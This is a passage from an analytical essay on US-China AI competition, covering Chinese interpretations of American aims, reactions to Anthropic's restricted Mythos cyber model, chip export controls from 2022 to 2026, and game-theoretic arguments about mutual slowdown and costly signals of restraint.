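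American officials have confirmed much of this. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. Trump's AI Action Plan calls for exporting the full range of American AI technology to allies and partners. In August 2026 a White House spokeswoman said the administration was promoting innovation to widen the American lead over the rest of the world, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI丨中國憂Mythos等模型或被用作進攻性武器*.

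These statements show a wish to stay ahead, which is not quite the same as a wish to keep China down. Both aims can lead to the same chip controls, since slowing a rival is one way to lengthen a lead, and a Chinese company that can't buy chips may not care which aim is behind the controls. The difference matters more in negotiations, because a government that only wanted to stay ahead might accept limits that slowed both countries equally, while one that wanted China to be weak would have less reason to.

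Washington's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China is also hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the Chinese reading, because a government determined to hold China back whatever the consequences would not have allowed the sales. The decision is consistent with Cai's version, which describes the second Trump administration as more willing than Biden's to make commercial and political deals.

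Chinese writers are less convincing when they deny that China is competing too. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank that Western scholars generally link to China's Ministry of State Security, says that China does not see itself as a strategic competitor in AI. The military articles in the Lancaster study suggest otherwise. Qi Haotian also writes, in Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*, a collection from Tsinghua University, that each country regards the other as its main competitor in military AI. Qi adds that the rivalry is more than a security dilemma, because both countries want to use AI to shift the military balance in their own favour, not just to feel safe.

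### Faith, money and a divided government

Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University who often talks with officials at China's planning agency and foreign ministry, sees less calculation in American policy. In a September 2025 essay, *Sino–US Strategic Competition in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he compares American AI developers to Daoists in search of immortality. He writes that they expect a general-purpose model to reach sudden enlightenment and outdo human experts in every field, and that they hope this will win the competition with China but fear that China will get there first.

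Di suspects the moment may never come. He compares the investment boom to the dot-com bubble, and thinks the dream of superintelligence may be little more than a comfort to an American technology industry that is losing ground to Chinese competitors. If he is right, China can sell cheap, practical AI to the rest of the world and wait for the bubble to burst, without matching American spending on the most powerful models.

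His description fits some American companies better than the US government. Transformer found that some of Trump's advisers reject the idea of a race to AGI and define winning as having the world use American technology.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University gives a more measured account in the Tsinghua collection. He describes the American approach as "model-centric", in which the government helps a few large companies concentrate chips, data and money on improving their models, with AGI as the goal. He considers this a reasonable response to uncertainty, given American institutions, and sees China's emphasis on infrastructure and applications as another reasonable response.

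Lu writes that American groundwork for AGI began with *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 White House report. But the report concluded that general AI was at least decades away and should have little influence on current policy. Americans may make a similar mistake when they trace a Chinese AGI programme to the State Council's 2017 plan. Lu also writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI, which puts him on the "general-purpose" side of the dispute over how to translate 通用人工智能.

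Cai writes that American government agencies have different priorities. The Defense Department and intelligence agencies worry about worst cases, the Commerce Department also has to consider lost sales, and the State Department considers whether allies will cooperate. Companies disagree as well. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, Anthropic supports strict controls, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has argued against banning Chinese models. But Cai thinks nearly all of them agree that China is the main rival, and argue only about how to compete and how much to sacrifice in doing so.

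That is probably the most accurate of these readings, and it gives Beijing reason to keep talking to Washington. Chinese offers and threats might change the outcome if Americans disagree about how far to go, but there would be little point in trying if they were all set on containment.

### Mythos Preview and American capability

Chinese observers formed such judgements about America's aims after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic did not release the model to the public. It gave access to about a dozen organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

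Few Chinese commentators doubted what Anthropic said the model could do. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated reactions, describes the mood as close to grudging esteem, even though some Chinese users call Claude "anti-China AI". A pseudonymous security researcher, Wen'an, told a Chinese technology outlet that if Anthropic's account was all true, half the people in internet security "should just jump into a river". Wen'an then admitted to exaggerating, and said that the flaws Anthropic had published would not let anyone empty a user's payment account, but that attacks that once took experts months might soon need very little skill.

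China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC were more worried about who had access. Chinese banks, energy companies and government offices use much of the same open-source software as American ones. Members of Glasswing could learn about flaws and fix them early, while Chinese companies had to find them themselves and would stay exposed for longer. The analysts warned that the gap might widen and would be difficult to close in the short term.

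By June the comparison with nuclear weapons had become common. A Chinese trade newspaper, China Electronics News (2026), had reported in April that people in the industry called Mythos a "nuclear-grade" security model. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, made the comparison at length in a speech reported in The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos*. He put the best Chinese models 20 to 30 per cent behind the best Western ones and warned of "one-sided transparency", in which Americans could search Chinese systems for flaws while China remained blind. He argued that nuclear powers had avoided nuclear war because they deterred each other, so China needed an equivalent weapon.

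Zhou also used the speech to promote his own company's product, according to Trivium China's *Zhou Hongyi pitches a “Chinese Mythos”* (2026). He said that one of the company's tools had found 3,432 vulnerabilities, but The Decoder notes that no independent test backs up his claims.

Chinese observers were right to take Mythos Preview seriously, since it clearly beat the best public American models on one of CAISI's two hacking benchmarks. The IDC analysts were too pessimistic about how long the gap would last. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview on that benchmark in August, four months after the announcement. Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, came closer, predicting a Mythos-class Chinese model before the first quarter of 2027. But Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5, by the time GLM-5.3 appeared.

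### Mythos Preview and American purposes

Chinese commentators agreed much less about why Anthropic had withheld the model. An author for the technology outlet GeekPark took the safety explanation seriously and called the decision a high-stakes bet on responsible AI. Wen'an also thought it made sense to let large companies strengthen their defences first.

Others saw a commercial motive. Founder Park, a GeekPark publication for entrepreneurs, joked that "collecting protection money makes money too" and imagined Anthropic deciding whom to protect by how much they paid. The technology commentator Cyber Zen Heart noted that Anthropic planned to charge Glasswing members more for Mythos than for its previous best model, and saw both real concern about safety and a demonstration of pricing power. Founder Park also worried that if the best models stopped being public, developers who were behind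 could no longer distil them and would struggle even to learn how they worked.

Foreign-policy writers were more likely to see a national strategy. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (2026), Li Yan of CICIR called the selective release "an exclusive AI club" and an attempt to preserve American leadership through a closed monopoly. Li concluded that China needed independent technology and that the world needed multilateral rules, for which China's Global AI Governance Initiative already offered principles. The article appeared in English on a site about US-China relations, so it was probably meant to persuade foreigners as well as analyse Mythos.

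Li was right that Anthropic wanted to preserve American leadership, but the April decision is weak evidence of this. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from nearly everyone, including most Americans, and a company that worried only about misuse would have done the same. The better evidence is that Anthropic had blocked Chinese-controlled companies from its services in 2025, citing US national security, and openly favoured an American lead of 12 to 24 months in its May 2026 policy paper. Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, also told a Senate committee in December that the leading country in AI would shape the global order. Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, complained in *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) that the May paper favoured slowing China down over cooperation.

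It is a mistake to treat Anthropic's views as American policy, just as it would be to assume that DeepSeek's founder speaks for Beijing. The US government's handling of Mythos was erratic. On 12 June the Commerce Department barred people who weren't US nationals from using Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. Zhou cited the ban on Fable 5 as proof that Washington "must ensure that it alone possesses this capability". The department lifted the ban about a week after reports of his speech.

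The ban also covered foreign employees of American companies and security experts in allied countries, as Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) explains. It therefore fitted Zhou's theory of an American monopoly better than the idea of a policy aimed specifically at China. Its reversal fits neither explanation very well and looks more like the product of the divided government that Cai describes.

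### The refused request

The New York Times reported that, soon after the announcement, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic officials for access to Mythos at a closed-door meeting in Singapore, according to Telecom Live's *‘Chinese request’ to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, was hosting an unofficial dialogue there. Anthropic refused. Staff at the White House National Security Council were alarmed when they heard, and US officials told the newspaper that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request.

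A country would ask for the model whether it wanted to repair its own software or attack other people's, and Anthropic would have refused whether it feared misuse or wanted to keep China behind. The request and the refusal should therefore have changed few minds, but each government could easily take the other side's behaviour as confirmation of what it already believed.

Complaints about exclusion began before the request became public. The IDC analysts objected to Glasswing in April, and Li's June article doesn't mention the refusal. The clearest sign that the refusal mattered came in August, when Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials saw models like Mythos as potential offensive weapons and questioned why Anthropic denied China access for normal purposes. Searching software for flaws is a normal purpose, but the same search can also be used to prepare an attack.

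Bloomberg's sources also said that Beijing wanted a "win-win" approach to talks on AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September. According to InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), which summarised Bloomberg's report, officials planned no immediate action against American AI companies but were working out possible responses, such as sanctions, in case Washington moved against Chinese companies. The officials' alarm is compatible with their wish to talk, since a government has more to gain from rules on AI attacks if it thinks it is vulnerable to them.

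The public tone then hardened. On 30 August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said that before substantive talks could take place, Washington had to prove that its own AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The account often hints at official thinking, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account also described American proposals for controlling AI as an attempt to make China accept an order partly defined by American companies. With talks only weeks away, these statements may have reflected an opening negotiating position as much as a settled belief.

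Two weeks later the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in an article in the journal of China's internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen wrote that such models were making it much easier to find flaws and turn them into weapons, putting China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He also warned that countries ahead in AI might use national security as a reason to restrict technology and monopolise standards, according to a Bloomberg report carried by InternetUA.

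American hacking was only the second of the six risks on Chen's list. The first was that "hostile forces" would use AI to spread rumours and threaten the party's political security. *The Record*, an American cybersecurity news site, headlined the story *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026), while China Daily's English headline was *Minister calls for AI risk control system*.

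The warnings about Mythos came from technology writers in April and from a minister by September. This doesn't prove that officials became more worried, because they may have been worried from the start and said so only later. If Beijing did approve the request made in Singapore, someone in Beijing took Mythos seriously within weeks.

Some Chinese engineers had also come to distrust Anthropic. Irene Zhang reports in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026) that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote a widely shared blog post in September saying that everyone should have cheap and open access to the most advanced AI, and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control it. DeepSeek competes with Anthropic by publishing its models, but Liu also admitted that he expected AI to match his programming skills within a year.

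Chinese academics continued to argue for dialogue. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua warns in *Beyond the AI Race* that when trust is low, one government may mistake another's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack, and proposes ways for the two countries to communicate about such incidents. Cai wants both countries to rule out AI attacks on hospitals, power grids and nuclear facilities.

The fear that the United States could use such models against China is reasonable, since the capability is real and each country has long accused the other of hacking its infrastructure. There is no public evidence that the United States has used Mythos this way. Chen did not allege an attack, though he had good reason to publicise one if his ministry had found it. His silence is only weak evidence that no attack occurred, because intelligence services often keep quiet about intrusions they are still watching.

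## What each side thinks the other believes

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on AI companies to slow down. The heads of OpenAI and xAI quickly agreed (Smith, 2026, *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*). Many Americans objected that China's leaders would never do the same. Chinese commentators answered that the executives saw a slowdown as a way to keep China behind. Both responses depended on guesses about what people in the other country were thinking.

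There is very little direct evidence of what each side thinks the other believes. No published survey appears to have asked officials or experts in either country what the other side believes about AI. The closest source is *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study about whether AI could soon speed up its own improvement. Participants who knew Chinese research circles reported widespread doubt that it would. One of them, a professor from China, said of Chinese AI companies, "They just want to use AI to make some money." The study calls its international comparisons speculative. It interviewed researchers, not officials, and they described what Chinese colleagues think about AI rather than what those colleagues think Americans believe. Almost everything else comes from essays, podcasts and state media, whose authors usually want to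 persuade.

### "China won't slow down"

The journalist Derek Thompson often hears the same argument when he talks to people about AI safety. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, sets it out in four steps:

1. The United States must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control.
2. It can't slow down unless China does.
3. China won't slow down.
4. Therefore the United States can't slow down.

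Many of the people who made this argument to Thompson first told him that they weren't experts on China, so he interviewed a dozen people who were. According to *Chinese AI*, the host of The Cognitive Revolution podcast had a similar experience at a conference in Berkeley, where many policy discussions, including some with technical staff at leading developers, started from the assumption that China will "never slow down". People said this in conversation, with no voters or regulators to impress, so most of them probably believe it.

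The second step is too strong. A country that leads by eight months could pause for four and still be ahead, even if its rival kept going at full speed. Amodei's proposal relies on this margin. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026) cites a Reuters report that he wants democracies to slow down only as far as they can without losing their lead over China. The margin may be larger than it looks. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute told Thompson that Chinese developers see themselves as fast followers who can build on American work on safety and security. If that is right, an American slowdown would leave them with less American work to follow.

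The third step combines two claims. The first is that China won't slow down while the United States races, and there is good evidence for this. In July more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking Washington to help pace development, but Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit?*, saw no sign that Beijing wanted to slow down. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, reports that Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount".

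The other claim is that China wouldn't slow down even if the United States did so first and Beijing could verify it. The argument depends on this claim, but nobody has tested it, because the United States hasn't slowed down. In the assurance game at the start, mutual restraint is worth 4, racing alone 3, mutual racing 2 and restraint alone 0. Suppose China has a 10% chance of holding back if it sees the United States racing, and a 70% chance if it sees the United States holding back. Restraint is then worth 0.7 × 4, or 2.8, and racing 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 2, or 2.1. An American who wrongly used 10% in both cases would value restraint at only 0.4 and decide to race.

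There is some evidence that China might agree to slow AI development. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Xi Jinping's call in July for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for a global framework based on consensus. MIRI, an American research institute, campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, and its memo collects only the hopeful statements. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) also describes Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the dangers that worry Anthropic's researchers, but these preparations don't show that China would agree to slow down.

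Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, interviewed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, calls the whole argument "complete BS". He says China already regulates AI more than the United States or Europe does, and that its internet regulator has checked 700 or 800 models before their release. This answers the belief that Beijing leaves its AI companies alone well, but it is a weaker reply to the argument itself. Graylin adds that the rules haven't slowed Chinese developers much, so they can't show that Beijing would accept a large slowdown.

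The third step usually depends on Americans believing that Chinese leaders think whoever leads in AI will dominate everyone else. This belief is the weakest part of the reasoning. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that AI is now the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that they see it as a way to help a huge range of industries. He said that Americans, unlike China's leaders, fit every new development into a story about AGI. He also doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive strategic advantage, and says that specialists in nuclear security find the idea hard to accept. Americans may therefore be wrong about the advantage AI would give, about what Chinese leaders believe, or about both.

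China's leaders could also refuse simply because they think Americans won't slow down. They have grounds for thinking so. In September President Trump said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). If this belief is the main obstacle, each country is racing because it expects the other to race, and Americans who argue that China would refuse to slow down are making that refusal more likely.

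Sheehan calls the situation a real prisoner's dilemma, but many people who make the argument are describing an assurance game, in which each side would slow down if the other did. Graylin recalled Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind saying, in an interview he had just watched, that they would like to slow down but couldn't because China wouldn't. For someone in that position, the choice depends on what they believe China would do.

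Others may make the argument mostly because it is useful to them. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that the United States would lose its edge over China under a moratorium, and also that AI companies can regulate themselves. Someone who believes companies can regulate themselves would probably oppose a moratorium whatever China did. A specific, checkable offer from Beijing would separate people who sincerely worry about China from those who find the argument useful, since the first group should then change their minds. If Beijing turned down an equally specific American offer, that would be the best evidence that the argument is right, whereas general speeches from either government settle very little.

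### A slowdown as containment

Three Chinese analysts interviewed by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* all said that the American executives who wanted to slow AI down and the politicians who refused were both trying to preserve American dominance. The interviews appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Eight days later, on 24 September, the day Xi visited the White House, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reprinted the article as *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026).

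Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said that anyone whose lead is shrinking naturally wants everyone else to slow down. He didn't expect American companies to slow down themselves: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, called the talk of runaway AI a face-saving excuse for companies whose enormous investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage.

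These analysts think American executives believe a slowdown would keep China behind. But if only American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would catch up sooner, so containing China would also require other measures. Amodei called for such measures along with the slowdown, asking Washington to tighten chip controls and crack down on distillation.

He told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal was what to do if China didn't slow down too. To win over Americans who were sure it wouldn't, he had to promise that the United States would stay ahead. But that promise is also the best evidence for the Chinese belief that a slowdown is a trap, so the American belief that China won't slow down helped to produce the Chinese one.

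Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Chinese official is initially 60% sure that the executives mainly want to hold China back. The official expects executives with that aim to attach chip controls to a slowdown proposal 80% of the time, and executives who mainly fear AI to do so 40% of the time. If the proposal includes chip controls, the official's suspicion rises to 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.16), or 75%. Without them, it falls to 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.24), or 33%. An honest offer that includes chip controls would therefore increase the official's suspicion, even though the official is reasoning correctly.

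Earlier statements had added to the suspicion. In its May paper, Anthropic had urged democracies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". A research centre at Fudan University summarised the paper, bluntly but not unfairly, as a call for the United States to slow China's AI development. Invitations to talk also aroused suspicion. Before the September summit, according to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that Washington would tighten its controls anyway.

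Another analysis from Fudan University is less dismissive. It accurately describes one of Anthropic's ideas for a pause as a step that laboratories in several countries would take together, subject to verification. It concludes that the United States and China would both have to take part.

Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese trade academy and one of Global Times' analysts, said that Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others", so they expect any country that gets ahead to push them down. He may be right about some Americans, but he was also attributing a motive to people he couldn't observe, as he accused them of doing.

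The Chinese foreign ministry's response shows how easily a reply can be misunderstood. On 14 September, spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) presented this in English as an answer to calls for a slowdown. An American site drew the obvious conclusion in its headline, *Chinese Government Dismisses Tech Billionaire Calls for an AI Slowdown as "Fear-Mongering"* (Wilkins, 2026).

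In Chinese, Guo had objected to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". According to Sputnik's Chinese service, the reporter had asked about both the calls to slow down and the claim that a Chinese advantage in AI could endanger American national security. Chinese state media emphasized different parts of the question. In *外交部：散播威胁叙事只会干扰AI全球治理进程*, a report for the state broadcaster CCTV, Zhu and Wang (2026) described a question about American companies calling Chinese AI a threat, while Xinhua's Chinese report led with the slowdown. Guo may have been rejecting a slowdown or objecting to Americans who call China dangerous. Anyone who read only the English headline would have taken his answer as more proof that China won't slow down.

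It is hard to tell how much of the containment reading is sincere. Global Times published it in English shortly before a summit where Beijing could gain by treating restraint as an American demand and seeking concessions in return. On the eve of Xi's visit, China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) was milder and discussed how to develop and govern AI effectively. State newspapers may have adjusted their tone for the occasion. But the containment reading fits what Anthropic had written so well that many Chinese readers could have reached it on their own.

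The best evidence against an American plan to hold China back would be an American company that slowed down, to its own real disadvantage, while its Chinese competitors carried on. Some individuals have already made sacrifices. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic that September and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. A plan to hold China back doesn't explain why he would give up his job, but a Chinese official can infer little from his sincerity about the executives he left behind.

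### Hoping that a rival won't notice

Some Americans have been glad to think that China's leaders don't take AGI seriously. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan at the White House, told the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025 that "thank god" the PRC didn't currently strike him as "that AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI will matter more than almost anything else. He feared what would happen if Beijing became convinced only after it had fallen far behind.

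A government that expects AGI has a reason to keep quiet about it. A rival that doesn't expect AGI won't race to build it, and is less likely to attack data centres to stop someone else from building it. Gwern notes in *'Winning' AI Arms Races* that a race is easy to win when only one side is running, but that running can start the race one hoped to avoid. Warning a rival that AGI is dangerous can have the same effect, because the warning also implies that AGI is powerful, and the rival may act only on that.

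Rendall and colleagues argue that leaders who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may be less likely to start a preventive war, but may also underestimate the danger of losing control of AI. They won't see much point in negotiating limits on something they don't expect to exist.

The payoffs used above allow a rough comparison between warning China and staying silent. If the United States races while an unaware China doesn't, it gets 3. If it warns China, it gets 4 when the warning leads to mutual restraint and 2 when it starts a race. A warning is worthwhile only if the chance of mutual restraint is above 50%. But China may find out anyway. If there is a 60% chance that it does and starts racing, silence is worth 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 2 = 2.4, and a warning is better as long as the chance of mutual restraint is above 20%. Ball's fear strengthens the case for a warning, because a race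 against a frightened rival that found out late could be worse than an ordinary one.

Ball thinks Beijing sees AGI as a minor concern. Hoping that it continues to do so is also dangerous, because Beijing could learn of the hope. If it did, it would know that Americans expect AGI to be decisive and that their silence was deliberate. It would then have good reason to distrust later assurances, including honest ones. Beijing could find this out from public sources, since Ball said it on a podcast and American politicians talk constantly about winning. Ball wasn't recommending secrecy. He wanted the two governments to start exchanging information about AI capabilities and evaluations.

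His argument is weakest where he infers what Chinese leaders think from what they say. A government that took AGI very seriously and knew it was behind would also have reason to say little, since talking about it could alarm Washington and bring tighter chip controls, so their silence could reflect either discretion or a lack of interest. How they allocate their scarce chips is better evidence, and so far it suggests that AGI is not their main aim.

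Ball's picture is also out of date, at least for Chinese companies. Thompson writes that experts are less certain than they were that China isn't pursuing AGI, and cites a leaked transcript from May 2026 in which DeepSeek's founder privately repeated his AGI ambition to investors. jacquesthibs reports that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". His impression is that Chinese companies now believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. Officials may have different worries. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) describes Beijing's more immediate fear as people using AI to tear society apart.

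Smith wants Americans to speak up. "We need to make CHINA properly scared," he writes. But American warnings now reach people who suspect them of being a form of containment. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan 2026) argues that Chinese policymakers have to see AI safety as a domestic priority, not a foreign demand, as they came to see climate change after a turning point in the late 2000s. The article on AI and human survival that the party journal *Qiushi* published in November may therefore do more than any American essay, since no Chinese official can dismiss it as an American plot. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called its language on the subject the strongest yet in such an authoritative outlet.

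## Export controls, public statements and restraint as signals

The *Qiushi* warning may persuade Chinese officials because they can't attribute it to an American motive. Governments judge each other's actions in much the same way. An action's value as evidence depends on who else would have taken it, so a concession that a hostile state would also have made is no evidence of friendliness, however generous it looks.

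A country that invites foreign inspectors into its largest AI data centres risks losing some trade secrets. If it is secretly training models for its army, it also risks exposing that programme, so it probably wouldn't invite anyone. The invitation is a costly signal because a state with a secret programme would lose much more by making it than a state without one. Expense alone proves little, because a hostile government could also afford to destroy a billion dollars of its own money as a show of goodwill.

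### Four kinds of cost

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), CSET applied a standard list of four costly signals to AI. The examples in the table are CSET's.

| Kind of cost | When the state pays | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test AI models |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
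| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing checks on how data centres use their chips |
| Reducible cost | Now, but its later conduct can offset some of the cost | Investment in models that people can interpret more easily |

Reducible costs are the least familiar of these. A state that builds bomb shelters pays for them at once, but they save lives if war comes, so building them makes a threat to fight more believable. To reassure a rival, a state would instead need to spend money that it recovers by keeping the peace.

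*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) asks whether any of these signals could convince a rival that the United States would not use very powerful AI to threaten the rival's survival. Patell and Guest adapted a game from the study of international crises. In their version, one state is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage and is either restrained or aggressive, but its rival doesn't know which. The rival sees a signal and decides whether to attack first. If it doesn't attack, the leading state gains its advantage and chooses whether to use it.

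A hypothetical example shows why most signals fail here. In this example, war would leave each side 30 worse off, and domination would be worth 50 to an aggressive state and nothing to a restrained one. The rival will attack unless it receives a signal. A restrained state would accept a sunk cost of up to 30 to avoid the war. An aggressive state would accept up to 80, because it would avoid the war and also get to dominate. It can therefore match any sunk cost that a restrained state would accept. Installment costs fail for the same reason.

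Tying hands can work if the penalty for breaking a promise is large enough. If an aggressive state gains 50 by dominating its rival, a penalty of 20 still leaves it 30 ahead, so it will break the promise. A penalty of 60 would leave it 10 worse off, so it leaves the rival alone. The rival is then safe even though it still can't tell whether the state that made the promise is aggressive.

A real penalty that large is hard to find. The usual one is damage to a government's reputation, but Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Other countries might be unable to punish a state that had become far stronger than all of them. A penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made rich and powerful, which Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*.

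They also describe a *type shift problem*. In the standard models, a state's intentions stay fixed, but governments and the people in them change. A president's promise is evidence of that president's intentions, but a rival also has to guess what the next president will want.

CSET was more hopeful about sunk and installment costs, but it was writing about ordinary military and commercial competition. A state has less to gain from deceiving its rival in that setting, so a smaller cost can be enough to deter it.

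### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

American controls on AI chips were costly to American companies from the start, but several intentions could explain them. The Biden administration began restricting advanced chips in October 2022, citing concern that the Chinese military could use them, according to DW. Chinese scholars such as Cai Cuihong saw the controls as an attempt to limit China's AI capability as a whole. In December 2024, after further American restrictions, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium and other minerals used in chips and weapons.

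A neutral observer could not have told from the rules alone whether Washington wanted to keep AI from China's army, preserve its own lead, or weaken China's economy. The controls affected ordinary companies as well as military ones, but a government concerned only with the army might have imposed the same controls. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) points out that armed forces can cheaply adapt a civilian model, which makes it hard to tell why a state is developing one. Jake Sullivan's call a month earlier for the largest possible lead was better evidence of Washington's aim than the controls were.

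In 2025 American policy changed direction several times. In January the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May, after protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, Becher describes how Washington also halted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April and allowed them again three months later. An observer could infer quite a lot from these reversals about how long an American rule was likely to last, but little about American aims.

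On 8 December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. According to Fortune (2025), he said the policy would support American jobs and benefit taxpayers, and that the US government would take 25%. He promised conditions to protect national security and excluded Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell and Rubin chips. Trump said Xi had "responded positively".

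In January 2026 Chinese customs authorities told customs agents that H200 chips were not permitted to enter the country, according to a Reuters report carried by The Standard in Hong Kong. Officials also summoned technology companies and told them not to buy the chips unless necessary. One person briefed on the matter called the restrictions "basically a ban for now". Reuters could not establish the motive. Beijing may have wanted to protect Chinese chip makers, avoid dependence on a supplier that Washington could cut off, or keep something to bargain with.

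Beijing's later behaviour fits the first two explanations somewhat better. In July an American official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing approved the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company had American permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. This gave the companies computing power while leaving most of the home market to Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

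Washington then tightened its rules on chips outside China. A rule published on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides "significant" computing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on that scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there may pass the chips on.

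The Commerce Department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), said the rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round existing controls. It also announced, unusually for an agency, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Earlier that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had confronted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in the White House Situation Room, according to a CNN report summarised in *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The head of BIS had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

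A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the rule "typical economic coercion" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that American officials were already preparing for a Chinese response when they announced the rule.

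But on 24 November Beijing extended its pause on the minerals ban, although it could easily have retaliated by letting the pause expire. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, said that American agencies had "different practices" and that China was showing some patience while Washington "tries to decide what they want to do". This suggests that at least some people in Beijing regard American policy as undecided, whatever the foreign ministry says. The evidence is not strong, because Xi might have waited even if he thought the Americans were set on containment. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) notes that he also wants stable relations before a party leadership congress in 2027.

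A neutral observer still could not tell from the controls whether Washington wanted only to stay ahead of China or also to keep it weak. But the November rule counts against the idea that the H200 sales marked a lasting change.

### Why loosening need not reassure

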